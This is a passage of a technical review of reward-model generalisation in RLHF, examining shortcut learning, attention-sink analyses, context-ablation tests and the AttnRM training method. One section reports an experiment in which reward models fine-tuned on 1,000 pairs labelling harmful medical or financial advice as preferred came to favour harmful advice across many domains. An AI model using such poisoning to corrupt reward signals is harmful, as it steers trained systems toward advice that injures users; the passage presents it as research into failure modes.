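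This calculation assumes that the labels contain no errors and that the features of a good response are the same in both domains. If the training data favour detail and the new domain favours brevity, the scorer will also fail on pairs that do not need the prompt. The calculation also assumes that the shortcut performs at chance on pairs that do need the prompt. If the wrong answers in those pairs tend to be more polished, the scorer might get only 30% of the pairs right, and its accuracy in the new domain would fall to 65%.

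The Bradley-Terry loss favours a model that uses the prompt, but this pressure can be weak once the model has found the shortcut. If the shortcut ranks 95% of training pairs correctly and gives every pair the same gap in reward, the best gap is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The average loss is then 0.20, compared with 0.69 for guessing, so the shortcut achieves 71% of the possible reduction. The rest of the reduction depends on the 5% of pairs that the shortcut ranks wrongly, which are hard to tell apart from labelling errors. Whether trained models actually neglect the prompt has to be measured.

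### Same accuracy, different rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues showed that preference pairs leave much about a reward model undetermined. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed within each size. They fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out pairs from the training distribution, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. Those of the largest size averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

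The reward models disagreed much more when choosing among a policy's answers. Given 16 answers to the same prompt, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different best answers more than half the time, at every size. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often. RLHF widened the disagreement because it moved the policy towards answers that one reward model overrated. All the models were trained on the same preference pairs, so the differences came from the starting network and the randomness of training.

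Malik and colleagues found a related effect in newer reward models, which slightly favoured text from the language model they were built on. The effect held when the models were grouped by training data. These experiments show that accuracy on the source data is not enough to identify the reward function a model has learned, and that the network's existing representations help determine that function. They do not show that any of the models ignored the prompt.

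### Hidden states and token-level cues

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues worked out how those representations shape generalisation. They compared reward models that have a linear head to implicit reward models, which compute the reward from the probabilities a policy assigns to a response. Both kinds can start from the same network and train on the same pairs with the same loss.

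To make the mathematics tractable, they froze the hidden states and trained only the final layer. They then asked how one training step on a pair (x, y⁺, y⁻) changes the reward of an unseen prompt and response (x̄, ȳ). For a model with a head, the change is:

Δr(x̄, ȳ) = η × g × ⟨h(x̄, ȳ), h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)⟩

Here η is the learning rate, h is the hidden state at the end of the response, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. The factor g = σ(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)) is large when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. If the chosen and rejected hidden states are (2, 1) and (1, 1), their difference is (1, 0). The update then raises the reward of every unseen response in proportion to the first number in its hidden state, whatever words it contains. The model therefore learns to reward whatever that number tracks, which could be correctness in general or a formatting habit.

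For an implicit reward model, the change in reward also depends on the exact tokens. The formula has a term for every combination of a token in the unseen response and a token in the training responses. The term's coefficient is positive when the two tokens match, but it can be negative when they differ, especially if each would have been likely in the other's place. Training can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase of the chosen response.

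Razin and colleagues proved an extreme version of this for one-token responses. An implicit reward model stays at 50% accuracy on tokens absent from the training set, however good its hidden states are. But with enough training, a reward model with a head correctly ranks every pair that the widest-margin separator of the training hidden states does.

The test of this prediction used prompts that ask whether a language model agrees with a statement. The chosen responses expressed agreement and the rejected ones disagreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked every pair correctly in the original wording. On paraphrases, the models with a head still ranked every pair correctly, but the accuracy of the implicit ones fell to about 2%, meaning they almost always preferred disagreement.

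The larger experiments trained every parameter of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters each. The table gives average pairwise accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Test data | With a head | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
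| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Other mathematics pairs | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

A reward head clearly helps when the wording changes, but not when the subject changes. After training on chat, the implicit models scored almost 10 points higher on mathematics and code than the models with a head. Razin and colleagues leave investigating this gap to future work. After training on mathematics, both kinds of model scored about 97% on the mathematics test set and close to chance on chat and code.

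Razin and colleagues also rejected the popular explanation that implicit reward models are weaker because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained implicit models and models with a head to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The implicit models scored 99.3% on the test pairs, against 98.0% for the models with a head, but generated no correct cycles.

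### What the reward-shift bound covers

The bound that Tang and colleagues proved, error ≤ C × √L, describes the loss of accuracy in terms of how often different cases occur. Let w(x, y) be the frequency of a prompt and response in the policy's use divided by their frequency in the reward model's training data. The coverage coefficient is:

C = √(E[w²]) = √(1 + χ²(D_policy ‖ D_train))

E is the average over the training distribution, and χ² is the average squared distance of w from 1. If the two distributions are identical, w is always 1 and C is 1. The bound holds because the policy's average error equals E[w × e], where e is the error, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits that to √(E[w²]) × √(E[e²]), which is C × √L.

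Suppose a reward model has learned the response-only shortcut, and cases that need the prompt make up 10% of the training data and 50% of the policy's use. Then w is 5 for those cases and 0.56 for the others, and C is 1.67. If the reward is 0.3 too high on the cases that need the prompt and exact on the others, L is 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009. The bound on the average error is 0.158, and the actual error is 0.15. If cases that need the prompt make up only 1% of the training data, C rises to 5.0. If they are missing altogether, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Tang and colleagues assume this doesn't happen, but it does when a domain is absent from the training pairs.

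The bound also counts errors that don't affect how responses are ranked. A reward model that scores every response 0.2 too high ranks all pairs correctly and would not distort a policy's training, but its √L is 0.2. The cancelled offset c(x) can inflate L in the same way. The bound also has no term for how the model computes its reward. C depends on the data and the policy, so training the model's attention could tighten the bound only by lowering L.

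### Information missing from the labels

Everything so far assumes that the labels reflect one reward function that a good enough model could recover. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what happens when this assumption fails, in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the criterion the rater was applying.

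Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose the information is a small nuisance, worth −1, to the 80% of users who are well off, and worth +10 to the other 20%. Its average value is +1.2, but responses that leave it out win 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to give responses that include it a low score.

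Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited and evenly sampled comparisons, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. This depends more on how many raters prefer a response than on how strongly they prefer it. They also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

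They then trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, separately and combined. The combined data didn't show which criterion each label was based on, so the criterion was hidden context. They tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 3.7%, and the combined one 25.1%. In judging helpfulness, the harmlessness model was about as accurate as chance, at 49.5%, while the combined one reached 68.2%.

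One remedy does not target attention. The reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each response, and a cautious developer uses a low percentile of that distribution as the reward, which penalises answers on which helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. In one version, this cut the rate at which the model preferred harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4% without changing its accuracy on helpfulness.

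Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, considers attention too, but that of human raters. In Xing's model, the log-odds that a rater chooses one answer over another are:

log-odds = η + β × Δ

Δ is the difference in reward that the rater would find after full deliberation, β is the attention the rater gives to the comparison, and η (unrelated to the learning rate above) is a default pull, for example towards a familiar format. With no default pull, the rater prefers the better answer 62% of the time both when the difference is small but easy to notice (Δ = 0.5, β = 1) and when it is large but easy to miss (Δ = 5, β = 0.1), as a subtle but serious error would be. Bradley-Terry training treats the two as equally small differences in quality.

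β only rescales the reward if it is the same for every comparison and there is no default pull, but it can reverse the ranking if it varies. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C deserve rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Raters slightly prefer A to B and A to C, and they prefer B to C five times as strongly, because C's faults are obvious next to B. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, yet the Bradley-Terry fit puts B above A. More labels of the same kind would not help, because they reveal only the combined quantity η + βΔ.

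Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes between 32 chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous answers. Inconsistencies that no single set of scores can represent made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, against an expected 2.5% from sampling noise (p = 0.008). This excess is small and could also arise from pooling different users and prompts. More direct evidence comes from a perceptual experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their sensitivity to the same difference varied sixfold. Almost nothing about the size of the difference could be inferred from their choices, but it could be inferred from their response times. Recording raters' response times could therefore help to separate close calls from overlooked faults.

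### A preference that did spread

Training on narrow data does not always produce a narrow preference. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, fine-tuned two strong public reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers to requests for medical or financial advice. Each pair had a sound answer and a plausible but harmful one, and they labelled the harmful one as chosen. They tested the models on 799 pairs from eight areas of advice, written by a different language model so that a quirk of the training text could not explain the result.

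Before fine-tuning, neither reward model preferred harmful advice in any of these pairs. The Llama-based model preferred it in 86.0% of pairs from the seven other areas after training on medical pairs, and in 97.3% after training on financial pairs. The model trained on medical pairs preferred harmful advice in every pair about home safety, but in only 55% of those about relationships.

A control model, trained on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was chosen, preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of the test pairs. Fine-tuning itself may not account for all of this, because the politer answers were also vaguer and more reassuring, as the harmful answers tended to be.

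The preference spread less far beyond advice. On eight open-ended questions, the medical version chose the harmful answer in 16.9% of pairs, the financial version in 36.9% and the control in 0.1%. The two harmful versions chose it in 69% and 90% of pairs for a question about a husband, but in only 0% and 3% for one about historical figures. Their overall scores on RewardBench 2 fell by about 5 points, and they still usually ranked the correct answer first in its Safety domain. The preference they had learned extended beyond bad medical or financial advice, but not to every kind of harm.

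Puri and Prakash traced the reversal to the hidden state of the last token. Before fine-tuning, the hidden states of harmful and sound answers in the Llama-based model were 27.6° apart. Fine-tuning reduced this angle to about 3.5°, and training on the politeness control reduced it almost as much. Only the harmful training also turned the hidden states of harmful answers closer to the direction that the head rewards, by 1.0° to 1.4° more than those of sound answers. The head hardly changed, whereas in the simplified setting that Razin and colleagues analysed, the head changes and the hidden states stay fixed.

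Puri and Prakash ran nearly every configuration only once, tested only two reward models, both from the same developer, and used only data written by language models. They did not train a policy with the altered reward models, so the effect on a policy is unknown.

### Which preferences spread

Spreading probably requires that the network already represent the relevant distinction in the same way across domains. The original reward models separated sound from harmful advice by wide margins in all eight areas, so the 1,000 pairs only had to reverse an existing distinction. Puri and Prakash cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that in language models a narrow solution exists but the general one reaches a lower loss for a parameter change of the same size. Gradient descent will therefore tend to find the general solution. Helpfulness may lack such a shared distinction. That would fit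 Le and colleagues' finding that transfer losses were larger for helpfulness than for harmlessness, although answer length could also explain part of that gap.

A reward model can also carry a preference into a new domain without using the prompt. A rule based only on the response transfers perfectly if the same features mark the chosen response in both domains. Puri and Prakash matched the harmful and sound answers for length and hedging, which removes some cues, but a reassuring tone or advice to delay seeing a doctor might still identify many of the harmful answers. They did not report a test with the prompts removed, so their result does not show that the reward models compared the advice with the user's situation.

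Their control shows that fine-tuning on medical pairs does not by itself create a preference for harm, but they did not report whether the preference for politeness spread to other areas of advice. It may have spread just as widely, in which case the spread would not be specific to harmful content. A more informative experiment would train on two sets of pairs from the same domain, one where the responses alone determine the ranking and one where only the prompt does, and compare how far each preference spreads to other domains.

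## Where trained reward models direct their attention

The claim that reward models attend too little to the context comes mainly from one study, *Lost in the Context*. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with the ordinary pairwise loss on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of about 161,000 preference pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness. They then measured where the model's attention went and how its scores changed when they altered the context. Their remedy, AttnRM, adds a training term that rewards attention to the relevant parts of the context.

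### How one reward model divides its attention

The model's input consists of a start marker, the context, an end marker, the response and a second end marker. The model computes the reward from the hidden state of the second end marker. Dou and colleagues split each context in the validation set into five equal parts and averaged the attention weights over groups of four layers. The table adds the five parts together and shows shares as percentages. Some rows add up to 101 because of rounding.

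| Layers | Start marker | Context | End marker | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 36 | 22 | 30 | 13 |
| 5–8 | 49 | 5 | 40 | 6 |
| 9–12 | 44 | 10 | 37 | 9 |
| 13–16 | 45 | 12 | 37 | 7 |
| 17–20 | 44 | 13 | 37 | 7 |
| 21–24 | 36 | 22 | 31 | 11 |
| 25–28 | 33 | 20 | 27 | 20 |

The two markers took 60% to 89% of the attention. The context received 5% to 22%, with an average of 15%, and the response received 6% to 20%, with an average of 10%. The context's share was at least as large as the response's in six of the seven groups. Dou and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the model gives too little attention to the context and relies on the response.

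The comparison looks different per token because contexts are usually longer than responses, about three times as long in the helpfulness half of this data. If that ratio is typical, a response token received about twice as much attention as a context token. Neither comparison shows how much attention a good reward model should give to the context.

Attention shares also did not track accuracy. On RMB, the benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness scenarios, the markers received about 75% of the same model's attention, the context 14% and the response 12%. These shares are close to those on the validation set, but accuracy fell from 72.0% on the validation set to 56.2% for helpfulness and 66.7% for harmlessness on RMB. The two attention measurements aren't exactly comparable, because the RMB one covers all 32 layers and the validation one stops at layer 28.

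### Attention sinks

Transformers normally give a large share of their attention to the markers. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reported that language models give a great deal of attention to the first token, whatever that token is. In every layer except the bottom two, the last token often gave more than half of its attention to the first, averaged over 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens. Tokens that attract attention out of proportion to their meaning are called attention sinks.

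*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) reviews two explanations for attention sinks. Attention weights must add up to one, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first token is always visible. Sinks may also help the network by limiting how much each layer mixes information between tokens.

A sink can absorb attention without much effect because a token's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's keys and values in Llama 3 8B were much smaller than those of other tokens. The first token still drew attention because its keys pointed in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries. For example, if the first token has a weight of 0.40 and a value vector of length 0.1, it contributes a vector of length 0.04. If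 a phrase in the prompt has a weight of 0.10 and a value vector of length 1, it contributes a vector of length 0.10, so it has a larger effect with a quarter of the attention.

Two experiments suggest that most of the attention on the start marker has little effect. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed single attention heads from three language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and retested them on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Removing the heads that attended most to the start marker changed the results very little. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski deleted the start marker from the input of public reward models, which changed the penalty for pairing a response with the wrong prompt by at most 0.12 standard deviations of the models' scores. However, another token may have become the sink once the start marker was gone.

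The end marker between context and response is harder to interpret. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) found sinks at later tokens too, such as full stops, colons and line breaks, particularly in the intermediate layers. The end marker also separates text, so it could easily be a sink. But it can also attend to the whole context before it, and its hidden state may hold a summary that the last token then uses. If so, some of the 27% to 40% of attention on this marker is an indirect use of the context.

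The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines a sink as a token that receives high attention but carries little information, so attention weights alone cannot identify one. Researchers could test whether the end marker is a sink by measuring its value vectors, or by stopping the last token from attending to it and seeing how the reward changes. Dou and colleagues did neither, so the attention shares they report do not show how much the reward depends on the context.

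### Attention in correct and incorrect judgements

Dou and colleagues also compared the RMB pairs that their model judged correctly with those it misjudged. They divided each context into ten equal parts, mapped the attention on each part, and concluded that the model attends more to the context when it is right. The maps cannot support this conclusion because the ten shares add up to one in every group of layers. The shares show how attention is distributed within the context, but not how much the context receives in total.

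Averaged over the layers, the reward model gave the first two tenths of the context 26% of its attention in correct judgements and 17% in incorrect ones. It gave the last tenth 16% in correct judgements and 20% in incorrect ones. The greater attention to the beginning in correct judgements is surprising if attending more to relevant text makes a judgement correct, because the relevant text in HH-RLHF tends to be near the end.

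The difference is also only a correlation. The model was more accurate on harmlessness than on helpfulness, so the correct group probably has a larger share of harmlessness prompts than the incorrect group. If the two kinds of prompt differ in length or layout, the maps would differ even if attention had no effect on accuracy. A better comparison would match the two groups for scenario and length.

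Zang ran a similar analysis on the HH-RLHF test set, but divided the whole sequence of prompt and response into ten stages. Attention grew steadily across the stages in correctly judged sequences but jumped in the later stages in misjudged ones. Zang attributes this to the causal mask, claiming it prevents the model from interacting with earlier tokens, but the last token can attend to the whole sequence. The late jump could also mean that the misjudged sequences had longer responses.

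Zang also compared two reward models on a pair of replies to one customer complaint about a late delivery. The model that ranked the replies correctly had strongly negative attention scores between conflicting words, such as "expedited" in one reply and "wait" in the other. The model that ranked them incorrectly had no such scores. But a reward model of this type processes each reply separately, so scores between the replies don't affect its reward and can only have been computed afterwards, by combining the queries and keys.

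### Long contexts

Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *LongRM*, tested reward models on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. A preliminary experiment gave four generative reward models questions about a single document and synthetic reasoning problems, with 150 pairs per task in each of seven length ranges. Most of the models did well on contexts under 1,000 tokens, and one got nearly every document question right. At 4,000 tokens all four fell below 50% accuracy, and none recovered consistently at greater lengths.

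Ignoring the context cannot explain the worst scores, because a model that guessed would get about half the pairs right. Llama 3.3 70B got none right on the reasoning problems at 128,000 tokens. Tang, Ji and colleagues found that the models often failed to give a verdict in the required format, or gave an explanation that contradicted their verdict. Long inputs evidently disrupted how the models wrote their verdicts as well as how they used the context.

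On the wider benchmark, which has seven kinds of task, scores did not generally collapse at 4,000 tokens. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 74.9% at that length to 36.5% at 128,000 tokens, while Qwen2.5 72B rose from 61.4% to 80.8%. Scalar reward models, which cannot make formatting errors, mostly stayed above chance. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B averaged 72.8% over the seven pairwise tasks, and the older GRM-Llama3-8B averaged 58.3%.

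Tang, Ji and colleagues then examined attention on a synthetic task whose context contained supporting facts and distracting ones. They used two scores. The fact retrieval score asks how many tokens of a given kind are among the k tokens to which an attention head gives the most weight:

FR = |s ∩ T| / |T|

Here s is the set of those top k tokens at one output step, and T is the set of tokens in, say, the supporting facts. If the supporting facts have 20 tokens and 5 of them are in the top k, the score is 0.25. The final figure is an average over all heads.

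The second score estimates influence. For each layer it is:

IG = Σ |A ⊙ ∂L/∂A|

A is a head's matrix of attention weights, L is the loss on the correct output, ⊙ multiplies the weights and their gradients entry by entry, and the sum runs over the heads. A weight of 0.02 with a gradient of 10 scores 0.2, more than the 0.04 for a weight of 0.40 with a gradient of 0.1. The paper calls this an integrated gradient score, but the formula uses the gradient at a single point, while the standard integrated gradients method averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

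The two scores disagreed. Some tokens had a large influence even though few heads ranked them highly, while irrelevant tokens received a lot of attention. Tang, Ji and colleagues conclude that the model fails to attend to the tokens that matter, but a high influence score means those tokens already affect the output despite their small attention weights. The result is therefore at least as good a reason to doubt that attention weights show which tokens a model uses.

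### Do attention weights explain a decision?

Researchers have argued over whether attention weights explain a model's output ever since Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They studied networks with a single attention layer, which were common before transformers, and tested the weights in two ways.

Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the output and the change in the output when the word is left out. As Wiegreffe and Pinter note in their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), those two measures agreed well with each other, but attention did not agree strongly with either. Jain and Wallace then changed the weights in trained networks, either shuffling them at random or searching for weights as different as possible from the originals. They often found very different weights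 that produced nearly the same prediction, which makes it hard to say that either set of weights explains it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that such alternatives don't make the learned weights meaningless. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), they found that adversarial attention patterns performed less reliably than learned ones. The learned weights therefore carried some information about the task, even if other weights could produce the same prediction.

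*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) narrowed the original finding. It trained models to match a normal model's predictions while attending to different words. This worked for text classification, but not for question answering or natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). Attention may be less interchangeable in tasks that compare two texts, such as scoring a response against a prompt. But alternative weights may exist for these tasks that this method failed to find.

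Neither side's results transfer directly to reward models. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so information from the prompt can reach the last token by many routes, and the last token's attention weights show only the final step of each. As the dispute shows, stronger evidence would require researchers to change the attention in a trained reward model, leave everything else alone, and measure the effect on the reward. None of the three studies of reward models did this.

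### Cutting, removing and swapping the context

Another approach is to change the context and see how the reward changes. Dou and colleagues cut tokens from the beginning of the context and measured pairwise accuracy with what was left. Accuracy was 72.0% with the full context, 71.9% with the last half, 68.5% with the last 10% and 61.8% with the last 3%. They take the small drop after cutting 90% of the context as evidence that the model has learned a shortcut and relies mainly on the response.

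That inference is weakened because the cuts remove the earliest words first, so the user's latest message survives longest. One of the paper's example dialogues, about switching to a plant-based diet, has 99 words of context. Cutting 90% of them would leave "Are there any tips when switching to a plant-based diet?", which is the whole question. Cutting 97% would leave only "a plant-based diet". Accuracy falls most steeply, by 6.6 points, between the 90% and 97% cuts, which is where cuts would start to remove words from questions of this length.

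Dou and colleagues also split HH-RLHF contexts of more than 300 tokens into ten parts and asked GPT-4o which parts were relevant to judging the responses. Relevant material appeared throughout but was concentrated near the end, so even a model that used the context perfectly might lose little accuracy from the same cut. Useful controls would be to cut from the end instead, to remove the context altogether, and to train a second model on the shortened contexts to see how many labels depend on the missing text.

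Zang masked progressively more of the whole sequence, starting from the front. Accuracy stayed stable at first and fell sharply once more than 80% was masked. Judging by the average lengths in the helpfulness data, the response makes up roughly the last quarter of a sequence, so masking 80% would remove all of a typical prompt and the start of the response. This would suggest that the model needs the prompt very little, but the prompt ends at a different point in each example, and accuracy averaged over all examples cannot separate the effect of losing the final question from that of losing the response.

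Removing the prompt can also make a model seem to use the prompt less than it does. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested mathematics reward models trained on solutions labelled correct or incorrect instead of on preference pairs. In one test, a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B chose the best of eight solutions written by a much smaller model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four problem sets.

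| What the reward model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Question and solution | 35.2 |
| Solution only | 32.2 |
| Solution with another problem's question | 24.0 |
| No reward model (one solution per problem) | 24.8 |

Without the question, the reward model kept most of its benefit, probably because a worked solution repeats much of the problem. With the wrong question, it was no better than using no reward model. Xu and colleagues conclude that these models check consistency more than they understand the problem. But the model did use the question, since a model that ignored it would have scored 35.2% in all three conditions. In another of their tests, replacing the numbers in the question with random ones, which makes it contradict the solution, changed the rewards more than removing the question did.

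Modrzejewski and Radzikowski applied a swap test to six public reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three of them trained on preference pairs. They scored each response under its own prompt and under four others chosen at random. The wrong prompts lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations on average, and 88% to 99% of responses scored highest under their own prompt. A model that ignored the prompt would do no better than chance, which is 20%.

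The reward's arbitrary zero point for each prompt cannot explain this. A prompt that raises every score does so as often when it is the wrong prompt as when it is the right one, so the effect averages out. As a check, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every response with the same polite stock reply. The original prompt then won only 19% to 21% of the time.

Random prompts are an easy test because most concern a different subject. When the wrong prompts were related tasks that asked for something else, the penalty shrank to between 1.1 and 2.6 standard deviations. Keeping only the last user message in longer conversations changed scores by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations, so the earlier messages also affected the reward, though not necessarily correctly.

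The training loss also affected how much wrong prompts lowered the score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on the same responses, either with the Bradley-Terry loss or by predicting each response's rating. Both kinds ranked about 75% of held-out pairs correctly, but wrong prompts lowered the score by about 2.0 standard deviations with the Bradley-Terry loss and 2.8 with ratings. Training on pairs may therefore make the score depend less on the prompt, which pairwise accuracy does not reveal. The free offset could explain part of the gap, though, because it can add variation between prompts, which increases the standard deviation and makes the same penalty look smaller.

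### Contexts that should reverse the preference

To show neglect, Dou and colleagues edited the dialogue about a plant-based diet. In the original, the user asks for tips on changing diet, and a response about meal planning and nutrients gets a reward of 3.06. In the edited version, the user wants to reduce their environmental impact. The same response no longer answers the question, but its reward falls only to 2.91.

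These two rewards are not strictly comparable, because each context has its own arbitrary offset. The edited context might raise the score of every response, which would hide a large penalty for the mismatch. Scoring a second response that suits the new question would show whether there is such a penalty.

In another example from Dou and colleagues, a user who needs a laptop for office work receives a list of gaming laptops. The researchers changed only the final message, from a request for office laptops to a request for "a few more laptops", and the reward rose from 1.52 to 2.36. They count this as neglect because the user had mentioned office work earlier. The result could equally mean that the model responds strongly to the last message and overlooks earlier ones.

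Their test on the RPR dataset avoids the offset problem. RPR, which comes from *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, pairs one question and two responses with two scenarios that call for opposite preferences. The HH-RLHF model failed to change its preference in 81% of cases and reversed it correctly in 19%. A model that ignored the scenario would never change its preference, and one that chose at random would change it in half of cases. If an unchanged preference was right in one of the two scenarios, the model's pairwise accuracy was 0.81 × 0.5 + 0.19 = 59.5%.

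This is the study's best evidence that the model neglects the prompt, and it does not depend on attention weights. But counting reversals is a coarse measure, because a new scenario could shrink the gap between the two rewards from 2.0 to 0.2 and still count as a failure. The model had also been trained on HH-RLHF, which was not built around scenarios that reverse a preference. It may have registered the scenario without having learned how a scenario should affect the ranking, in which case more attention to the scenario would not fix the problem.

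Reversal tests give the clearest evidence that a model neglects the prompt, because a scorer that sees only the response has to fail them. Swap tests are better for showing that a model uses the prompt at all. Cutting the context is little use unless researchers know which pairs depend on the missing part. Newer reward models pass the easy swaps, but their RMGAP scores showed that they still do poorly when the prompts differ in a requirement rather than in subject.

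## AttnRM: rewarding attention to the relevant parts of the prompt

Dou and colleagues designed AttnRM on the premise that reward models attend too little to the context and often overlook the parts that matter. AttnRM keeps the usual architecture and adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss. One rewards high attention scores on the relevant parts of the context, and the other penalises scores concentrated on a few tokens. A language model marks the relevant parts before training, so the finished reward model needs no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

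### Marking the relevant text

Dou and colleagues cut each context into ten equal-length segments. For each segment, they gave a language model the full context, both responses and the segment, and asked whether the segment was relevant to judging the responses. The language model wrote out its reasoning, then answered yes or no. The added loss terms apply only to tokens in segments marked yes.

The instructions to GPT-4o label one response good and the other bad, so its marking can draw on the preference label as well as the text. Dou and colleagues compare the task to inferring facts, which GPT-4o does well. They checked its answers on a small labelled sample but give no agreement rate. The segments are also crude, since each is a tenth of the context. In a 300-token context, a segment is 30 tokens and may begin or end mid-sentence.

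The paper does not make clear how many training pairs the marking covered. The published algorithm marks every context, but according to the text, the work focused on contexts of more than 300 tokens. Le and colleagues count an average of only 162 tokens per prompt in the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, so most of those prompts probably fall below that threshold. The paper does not explain how the added terms treat short contexts.

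### The two added terms

For context token i in layer l, the attention score is:

A(i, l) = Q_eos · K_i / √d_k

Q_eos is the query of the end marker from which the model computes the reward, K_i is the token's key, and d_k is the length of the key. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads with separate scores, and the formula does not specify how to combine them.

The strength term Z is the average score over the set c of context tokens and the L layers:

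Z = (1/|c|) Σᵢ (1/L) Σₗ A(i, l)

The disparity term J measures how unevenly the scores are spread over the tokens:

J = √( (1/|c|) Σᵢ [ Σₗ A(i, l) − Z ]² )

Both terms are computed once for the chosen response and once for the rejected one, because the end marker's query depends on the response. Training minimises:

−E{ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + ½β[Z(x, y⁺) + Z(x, y⁻)] − ½γ[J(x, y⁺) + J(x, y⁻)] }

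E is the average over the training pairs, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.2. The added terms treat the two responses alike, so they contain no information about which one people preferred.

Dou and colleagues added the disparity term because the reward model tended to raise its average score by giving a few tokens very large scores. In a network with one layer and three relevant tokens, scores of 3, 0 and 0 and scores of 1, 1 and 1 both give Z = 1, but J is 1.41 in the first case and 0 in the second. If both responses produce the same scores, the added terms lower the loss by 0.5 − 0.2 × 1.41 = 0.22 in the uneven case and by 0.50 in the even one.

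The disparity formula appears to contain a misprint, since it subtracts an average over layers from a sum over layers. In a network with 32 layers and a score of 1 everywhere, Z is 1 but J is 32 − 1 = 31, even though the scores are all equal. The penalty would be 0.2 × 31 = 6.2 against a strength bonus of 0.5, so training would push the scores towards zero. Dividing the sum by L turns J into a standard deviation, which is probably what the code computes.

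The signs in the published algorithm also conflict with this objective. The algorithm adds Z to the ordinary loss, subtracts J, and applies gradient descent, which would train the model to attend less to the relevant text. But the trained model attended more to the context, so the code presumably follows the objective above.

### Raising the scores without moving attention

The paper's introduction describes the method as increasing softmax attention, but the strength term uses the scores before the softmax. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose the last token can attend to a start marker, a relevant token and an irrelevant token, and the strength term covers only the relevant one. Adding the same amount to all three scores would change the strength term but leave the attention unchanged.

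| Change | Scores (marker, relevant, irrelevant) | Strength term | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Raise the relevant score by 1 | 2, 2, 0 | 2 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 |
| Raise every score by 10 | 12, 11, 10 | 11 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |

Adding 10 to every score raises the strength term by 10 but leaves the attention weights unchanged, because the common factor of e¹⁰ cancels in the softmax. Doing this for both responses would lower the loss by 5, whereas a model that starts by guessing can lower its Bradley-Terry loss by at most 0.69. The disparity term would not prevent this, because the standard deviation of the scores also stays the same.

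A network can make such a shift if the keys share a component, since moving the query in that direction raises all the scores. Training for one epoch at a low learning rate limits the size of the shift, but the objective sets no upper limit.

A term based on the weights after the softmax would close this loophole. For example, the logarithm of the total weight on the relevant tokens does not change when all scores rise equally, and it cannot exceed zero. *Attend to Evidence* (2026) uses normalised attention for models that answer questions about images, and penalises attention outside a target region. It normalises over the image tokens alone, so its loss controls which part of the image receives attention but not how much attention the image receives in total.

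### Where the trained model attended

Dou and colleagues measured the attention weights of both models on a sample from RMB, which neither model was trained on. The table shows their figures averaged over all layers, with shares as percentages. The first row adds up to 101 because of rounding.

| Model | Start marker | Context | End marker | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42 | 14 | 33 | 12 |
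| AttnRM | 29 | 33 | 23 | 15 |

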